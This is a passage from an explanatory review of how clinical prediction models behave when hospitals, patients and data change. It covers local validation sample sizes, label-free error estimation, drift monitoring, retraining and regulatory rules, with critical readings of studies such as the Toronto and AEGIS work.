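*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) offers an explanation for why ordinary training works surprisingly well. In the standard image tests, the pictures change from one source to the next but the right answer for a given picture doesn't, so a single model can be right everywhere, and pooling the data is a good way to find it. When the same input has different right answers at different sites, a single model needs information about the site to be right everywhere.

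In the earlier lactate example, the two hospitals had different rules for ordering the test, so patients with an order had a 46% risk at one and a 9% risk at the other. A model trained on 1,000 patients from each hospital that uses only the order will estimate a 14% risk for patients with an order, which is wrong at both hospitals. A model trained without orders will give everyone a 5% risk and lose useful information. But a model given each hospital's ordering rule can get both risks right.

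Special training methods may do better on images. *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that invariant risk minimisation and a related method clearly beat ordinary training at recognising eye disease, and that its own refinement did better still. This is plausible because a damaged retina looks much the same everywhere, and many of the differences between images come from the camera. However, researchers who introduce a new method have less reason to tune the old one carefully. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* cites a comparison in which ordinary training, once carefully tuned, beat the leading alternatives on average.

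Another approach is to train a large network on many unlabelled health records before adapting it to a particular task. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* reports that this makes models more resistant to changes in the data over time. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* cites a study in which special training methods helped predict readmissions of diabetic patients across hospitals. So the poor results at Beth Israel Deaconess may not hold for every task.

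Adding data from more hospitals usually helps, but the benefit depends on which hospitals are added. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, trained models to predict death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Training on all seven raised the AUROC by 0.04 on average, at both academic and community hospitals. But fine-tuning a model on more and more community patients steadily worsened its performance at academic hospitals. One hospital got its best result when the team left out another hospital's data.

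### One outside test or a test at every hospital

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, argue that hospitals should test each model on their own patients before using it, and then keep repeating the test. This would replace external validation, which many researchers treat as the final test of whether a model is reliable.

Their main reason is that many models depend on how a hospital works as well as on its patients' biology. They would want to know how a model that predicts readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, when patients, treatment and record-keeping differ so much. They also point out that researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. They see Epic's decision to adapt its sepsis model to each hospital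 as an acceptance of this argument.

One proposal is for a hospital to test a model on past records first and then run it silently on current patients. The hospital can use data from the silent period to fine-tune the model, but it would then need new patients for the final test, because a model tends to perform better on the data used to adjust it than on new data.

External validation can still be useful if it covers enough hospitals. Suppose a model's sensitivity was between 88% and 92% at 20 very different hospitals, and a small clinic then finds that it detects 16 of 20 patients with the disease, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval for the clinic's result is about 56% to 94%, so the other hospitals' results are probably a better guide to the model's real sensitivity at the clinic, unless there is a reason to expect a difference, such as an unusual scanner.

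*All models are local*, a longer version of the argument, considers whether a hospital without its own data could rely on tests in a similar population. It argues that nobody has a validated way to measure how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients can still have different equipment and routines. This is a good reason to run a pilot first, but the paper goes too far when it suggests that external validation may not be necessary. A hospital choosing among ten models can't run ten pilots, and outside results can help it rule out the worst ones.

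### How many patients a local test needs

The number of sick patients needed to estimate sensitivity is roughly:

cases = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 139 patients with the disease (3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05²). If 2% of patients have the disease, the hospital has to test about 6,950 patients to find that many.

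| Margin of error | Sick patients needed | All patients, if 20% are sick | All patients, if 2% are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 175 | 1,750 |
| 5 points | 139 | 695 | 6,950 |
| 2.5 points | 554 | 2,770 | 27,700 |

A hospital with 1,000 suitable patients a month would need about seven months to reach 6,950. An equally precise figure for patients over 80 would take almost six years if they made up a tenth of the cases. Past records can shorten the wait, but they're little help if the hospital has just replaced its scanner.

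False alarms are much quicker to measure because patients without the disease are common. The same hospital would see 139 of them in less than a week. A short pilot can therefore show that a model raises too many false alarms, but it reveals very little about how many cases the model misses.

If a hospital tests a model on 139 cases this year and another 139 next year, the difference between the two results has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Sensitivity could fall from 90% to 85% and the hospital couldn't tell whether the drop was due to chance.

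Large failures are easier to find. The hip-fracture program detected 95.5% of fractures in Adelaide but only 30 of 40 at Stanford, and those 40 cases were enough to reveal a problem. It therefore makes sense for a hospital to run a small test even if it lacks the resources for a precise one.

Finding the cases a model missed can cost more than running it. Someone has to find out which unflagged patients were ill, perhaps by having a radiologist reread thousands of scans. Deaths are cheaper to count because hospitals already record them.

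Youssef and colleagues also say that local validation can measure whether a model is useful. A silent test can't do this, because nobody acts on the model's answers. The hospital has to switch the model on, preferably for some wards or clinicians at first, and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other patients.

### Estimating the error rate without local diagnoses

A hospital might avoid much of this work if it could predict a model's error rate from its patients' records alone. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) proposes a way to do this when the new hospital's patients differ from the old hospital's, and the old hospital has outcomes only for the patients its doctors tested.

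Suppose the two hospitals differ only in their patients' ages:

| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at the old hospital | 800 | 200 |
| Patients tested there | 400 | 50 |
| Tested patients for whom the model was wrong | 20 (5%) | 10 (20%) |
| Share of patients at the new hospital | 50% | 50% |

The model was wrong for 30 of the 450 tested patients, or 6.7%. This understates the error rate even at the old hospital, because doctors there tested older patients less often, and the model was wrong more often for those patients. If the untested patients in each age group had the same error rates as the tested ones, the model was wrong for 8% of all the old hospital's patients. At the new hospital, where half the patients are older, it would be wrong for 12.5%.

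Real records contain too many variables to divide patients into simple groups. Ulichney and Coston therefore use machine learning to estimate how often the model is wrong for each kind of patient, how likely the old hospital was to test such a patient, and how common such patients are at the new hospital. They then combine the results:

estimated error = average predicted error among the new hospital's patients + weighted average of (actual error − predicted error) among the old hospital's tested patients

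Tested patients get more weight if they resemble those at the new hospital and if the old hospital rarely tested patients like them. The second term corrects mistakes in the first. The remaining inaccuracy depends on the product of the mistakes in the predicted errors and in the weights, so if both are about 10% off, the result is only about 1% off.

The method needs four assumptions:

- The old hospital's records contain everything that affected both the decision to test and the outcome.
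- Patients with the same recorded information have the same risk at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of being tested at the old hospital.
- The old hospital had enough patients of each kind found at the new one.

Data from the two hospitals can't directly confirm the first two assumptions. The first fails if a doctor tests someone because of a worrying symptom that nobody writes down, and the second fails if a laboratory analyser reads too high.

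Ulichney and Coston tested the method on American intensive-care records, using it to estimate the error rates of a model trained at one hospital when it was applied at three others, whose patients differed in age, race or ethnicity. They simulated the outcomes so that they knew the true error rates. Their estimates were the least biased at all three target hospitals, but their typical error was no smaller than that of a simpler method at two of them, and the results at the third were too uncertain to tell. When they used real laboratory results as outcomes, they couldn't check the estimates, because there were no results for tests that doctors hadn't ordered.

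In further simulations that deliberately broke the assumptions, every method they compared became more biased as unrecorded factors had more influence on testing, or as the risks at the two hospitals differed more. Leest and colleagues found a similar weakness in their customer data. When the population changed and a data link failed at the same time, a standard weighting method's estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.06 when assuming that nothing had changed.

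These estimates seem most useful for deciding where to test first. If the predicted error rate is high even under favourable assumptions, the hospital can reject the model or test it with extra care. A low estimate isn't a good reason to skip the test.

### What set off alarms in Toronto

Monitoring could catch problems that arise after a model has passed its local test. Subasri and colleagues designed a system that looks for changes without waiting for outcomes. It compares the predicted risks for a group of new patients with those for earlier ones, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

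squared distance = average similarity of two earlier patients' scores + average similarity of two new patients' scores − 2 × average similarity of an earlier and a new patient's scores

Suppose two scores have a similarity of 1 if both are high or both are low, and 0 otherwise. If 10% of earlier scores and 30% of new scores are high, the average similarity is 0.82 between two earlier scores, 0.58 between two new scores, and 0.66 between an earlier score and a new one. The squared distance is then 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. It would be 0 if the shares were equal. The real measure makes finer distinctions between scores, and a statistical test then checks whether the distance is larger than chance would easily produce.

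Comparing scores makes sense because the model has 91 inputs, and many of them can change without much effect on its predictions. The team ran the system on old records to see which differences it would detect:

| Difference between the two groups | Did it detect a shift? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and more strongly in younger groups |
| Sex | No |
| Patients from nursing homes or acute care centres | Yes |
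| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Change in the number of BNP or D-dimer tests at one hospital | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No |
| Covid-19 pandemic as a whole | No, but it detected one in April 2020 |

BNP is a blood test for heart failure, and D-dimer is a blood test that helps rule out clots. Changes in how often doctors ordered them set off alarms, which fits the earlier evidence that test orders are informative in themselves. The troponin result is harder to interpret. The model may have relied so little on troponin that the new test hardly affected its predictions, or the monitoring system may have missed a change that mattered.

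Some of the detected shifts came with large losses of accuracy. After the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, the AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. After the BNP change, it fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The team checked many diagnostic groups, some of them small, so the largest falls may be partly due to chance.

### How much retraining gained

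The team then simulated retraining the model whenever the system detected a shift, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. Retraining worked best with data from the previous 60 days. Training on longer periods made the model lose older patterns or fit the recent data too closely.

Subasri and colleagues report that retraining during the pandemic raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model unchanged. This figure is hard to believe. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. The same kind of model had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups, and the system had detected no shift for the pandemic as a whole. Retraining may well have helped, but the reported gain needs checking before a hospital relies on it.

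The team tried many combinations of training period, alarm threshold and sample size, and the paper's main text doesn't mention testing the best one on a separate, later period. Some of the gain could therefore come from choosing settings that happened to suit those 18 months. The simulation also used old records, so it couldn't show the feedback loops that can occur when staff act on a model's predictions.

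### Harmless alarms and late answers

An alarm can detect a real change and still waste time. If a hospital opens a ward for young adults, a model that predicts risk of death will give more low scores because fewer of these patients are likely to die. That shift could set off the alarm even if every prediction is right.

Some alarms will also occur by chance. A hospital that tests for a shift every day and raises an alarm when the P value is below 0.01 should expect three or four false alarms a year even if nothing changes. With a cut-off of 0.05, it should expect about 18. These alarms would tend to cluster, because each two-week window shares most of its patients with the next day's window. If staff investigate several alarms and find nothing, they may stop investigating, just as nurses can stop responding to sepsis alerts.

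A hospital needs outcomes to tell whether an alarm matters, and these arrive late. Suppose a model starts missing more cases on 1 January, and an alarm goes off two weeks later. If the hospital sees 1,000 patients a month and 2% have the disease, it will have about 60 cases by the end of March. If sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%, the estimate from those cases will have a margin of error of about 10 points, so the hospital still can't be sure that anything is wrong. If confirming each diagnosis takes another two months, the hospital won't have even this estimate until June.

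It therefore helps to investigate the cause while waiting for outcomes, for instance by checking analysers and data links. Reviewing the few patients whose scores changed most may also be quicker than re-estimating the model's overall accuracy.

### Updates that add new errors

Retraining a model can fix one weakness but create another. Guan and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting, in which a model updated on new patients gets worse at a task it learned earlier, such as recognising a rare disease. If a hospital retrains on 60 days of data from 2,000 patients, and one in 1,000 has the disease, the new data will include about two cases. Test results on recent patients would hardly change even if the model could no longer recognise the disease at all. Developers can reduce the risk by mixing older cases into the training data or by keeping part of the model fixed.

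They can also require every new version to pass a set of tests before release. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how one team does this for Hyperscribe, a language-model system built into patient-record software. The team uses clinician feedback, technical monitoring and costs to identify possible changes, then runs each candidate version through all its test cases before releasing it. This testing can catch an error only if someone has written a test case that reveals it.

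Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, set explicit rules for the decision. Their system, developed at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, checks whether a new version of a model is fit for release and, separately, whether the version in use is still safe. The rules below come from their sepsis example, in which the original model had a sensitivity of 72.3%.

| Result | Main trigger |
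|---|---|
| Reject the new version | Sensitivity below 65% |
| Send it for clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or sensitivity more than 1.5 points below the original |
| Approve it with conditions | A moderate shift in the inputs (drift score from 0.30 to 0.70) |
| Approve it | No trigger above applies |
| Raise an alarm about the version in use | Signs of danger on new patients, such as an extreme shift (drift score above 0.90) |

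The drift score appears to be the share of the model's 34 inputs that differ significantly from the original data. For example, 14 of 34 gives 0.412, the score that led to the study's only conditional approval.

In the sepsis test, the researchers retrained the model ten times. The first five updates used data from new patients at the original hospital, and the system approved all five. For most of the others, they altered the data to produce each kind of decision. In the most extreme case, they corrupted 25,000 records, and sensitivity fell to 42.8%. The system rejected the update and raised an alarm. The AUROC was still 0.912, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC would have seen almost nothing wrong.

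Two of the system's decisions show how hard such rules are to write. It sent a version with a sensitivity of 70.2% for clinical review but approved the next one, with a sensitivity of 69.7%. The rules skip the comparison with the original when there is an alarm about the model in use, as there was for the second version. Afdideh and colleagues reason that a new version is more urgent when there is an alarm about the old one. That makes sense only if the new version does better on the patients who caused the alarm, and passing a test on earlier patients doesn't establish this.

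### A fixed test set can become outdated

The researchers also tried AEGIS on a model that outlines brain tumours, using scans taken before surgery and after treatment. Here the changes in the data were real. They scored each version of the model on a fixed set of scans and on newly arriving ones, using the Dice coefficient (1 is a perfect match).

By the seventh update, the score on the fixed set had reached 0.742. The next five updates scored between 0.698 and 0.723, and the system rejected all of them because the rules did not allow this score to fall. But the score on new scans rose from 0.892 at the seventh update to 0.931 at the eleventh. The rejected versions may have been better for new patients and worse for those in the fixed set.

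A hospital that still treats both kinds of patient may be right to reject such an update. But if a hospital's patients have changed permanently, the same rule would keep a worse model in use. Someone who knows which patients the hospital expects next year has to decide when to replace the test set.

### How many patients AEGIS needs to notice a change

The most realistic test of the alarm system compared two hospitals in the sepsis data. The researchers drew 100 batches of patients from each hospital, varying the batch size, and checked how often the drift score reached 0.30.

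| Patients in each batch | Average drift score at the other hospital | Batches from the other hospital that reached 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.039 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.266 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.396 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.538 | 100% |

No batch from the original hospital reached 0.30, but with 100 batches at each size, the real false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The difference between the two hospitals was the same in every row, but the score rose with the number of patients because larger samples make small differences easier to detect. A threshold that works at a busy hospital could therefore fail to trigger a warning at a small one. The small hospital could collect patient data for longer, but that would delay the warning.

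A high score also doesn't mean that the model is wrong, because AEGIS looks for changes in the inputs. Afdideh and colleagues leave the detection of concept shift to future work. They call the study a proof of concept and its thresholds illustrative. The system assumes that experts have labelled the new data correctly, and the researchers didn't measure how much work its reviews and alarms would create for staff.

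### What regulators require after release

According to *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, most medical AI systems now in use are still effectively locked, so they don't learn from new patients by themselves. Afdideh and colleagues summarise the rules for changing these systems.

In the United States, FDA guidance from August 2025 lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make and the tests each one must pass. Once the FDA approves it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't set a general numerical limit on how much accuracy a model may lose.

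The European Union's binding Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products after release. The AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk systems, which apply after transition periods, as the Greek news site Newsbeast notes. Article 43(4) of the Act lets manufacturers avoid a new assessment for changes they planned and documented in advance. Afdideh and colleagues say it is still unclear which changes are substantial enough to need a new assessment, and that the EU has no equivalent of the American plan.

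Reports of individual accidents are a poor way to detect a gradual decline in a model's accuracy. If a model begins to miss 10% of cancers instead of 5%, each missed cancer looks like an ordinary mistake, and nobody may notice that the number has doubled. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports to the FDA about AI devices, which concluded that the reporting system can't capture dataset shift because a shift isn't an adverse event.

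Hospitals' monitoring practices are harder to establish than manufacturers' obligations to regulators. Newsbeast cites a World Health Organization report in which 74% of EU countries said they used AI for diagnosis, but that figure doesn't cover monitoring. Newsbeast adds that public data in Greece don't show how many AI systems hospitals use or how hospitals check them after installation. It can even be hard to tell which products use AI. In a study of 1,546 software entries in the EU's medical device database, researchers found 386 products with documented AI functions, but only 28 of them could be identified as AI from the database alone.
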